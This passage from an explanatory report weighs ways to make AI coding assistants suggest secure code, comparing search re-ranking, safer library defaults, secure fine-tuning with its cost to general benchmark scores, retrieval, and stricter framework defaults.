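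The re-ranked search had a narrow reach even among people who used it, because it only moved labelled Stack Overflow pages, and the site received 32% of the clicks in the first study. Someone also has to keep labelling new pages. The team found that ordering the secure pages by votes worked almost as well as identifying complete examples by hand, but this still required knowing which pages were secure.

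A library's defaults reach everyone who uses it, but developers have to adopt the library first. In May 2016, PyCrypto had about 25 million downloads, while PyNaCl, the safer library, had 46,000. An assistant could speed up adoption considerably by recommending the safer library to everyone who asks.

Changing a model affects every later suggestion it makes to all its users. GitHub was able to make such a change to Copilot in February 2023, when it began to block some insecure patterns, as He and Vechev mention. Outsiders usually can't do the same for a commercial model, because methods such as SVEN and SecPI need access to the model itself. Retrieval works with any model, but only for teams that set it up.

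The drawbacks spread just as widely. One method in Shi and Zhang's comparison trained DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite on secure code, and the model's success rate on BigCodeBench, a set of general programming tasks, fell from 39.5% to 14.8%. A company would be unlikely to release a model that had become so much worse at ordinary work. A mistake in the training would also reach every user, whereas the forum classifier's wrong recommendation misled only the people who opened that page.

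### Old libraries and missing checks

A library's secure defaults help only if the model recommends that library. Public projects contain years of code written for older libraries, so models trained on that code may favor them. Mukherjee and Hellendoorn argue that models learn outdated patterns because most public projects are rarely updated, though they don't measure how often this happens. Their explanation fits the models that kept specifying the same old versions of Python libraries. But models can also stop using outdated methods, as those in Rashidi's test did with MD5 for passwords.

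Developers may abandon even the right library after the first error message, as the student who gave up bcrypt did. They are more likely to keep a default if it comes with the language or framework and works immediately.

Many of the remaining flaws are missing checks that depend on what the program is for. Shi and Zhang found that retrieval helped more with flaws that have a clear rule and a precise location than with flaws tied to a program's particular function. For example, "Use `yaml.safe_load()` instead of `yaml.load()`" applies in almost any program that reads YAML files, while rules about who may read which records differ from program to program.

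Defaults can even cause such a flaw, as when Home Assistant exposed its error log because it didn't require a login for static files. A stricter framework could refuse every request until the developer states who may make it. That would prevent a developer or an agent from forgetting the check, but either could still write the wrong rule.
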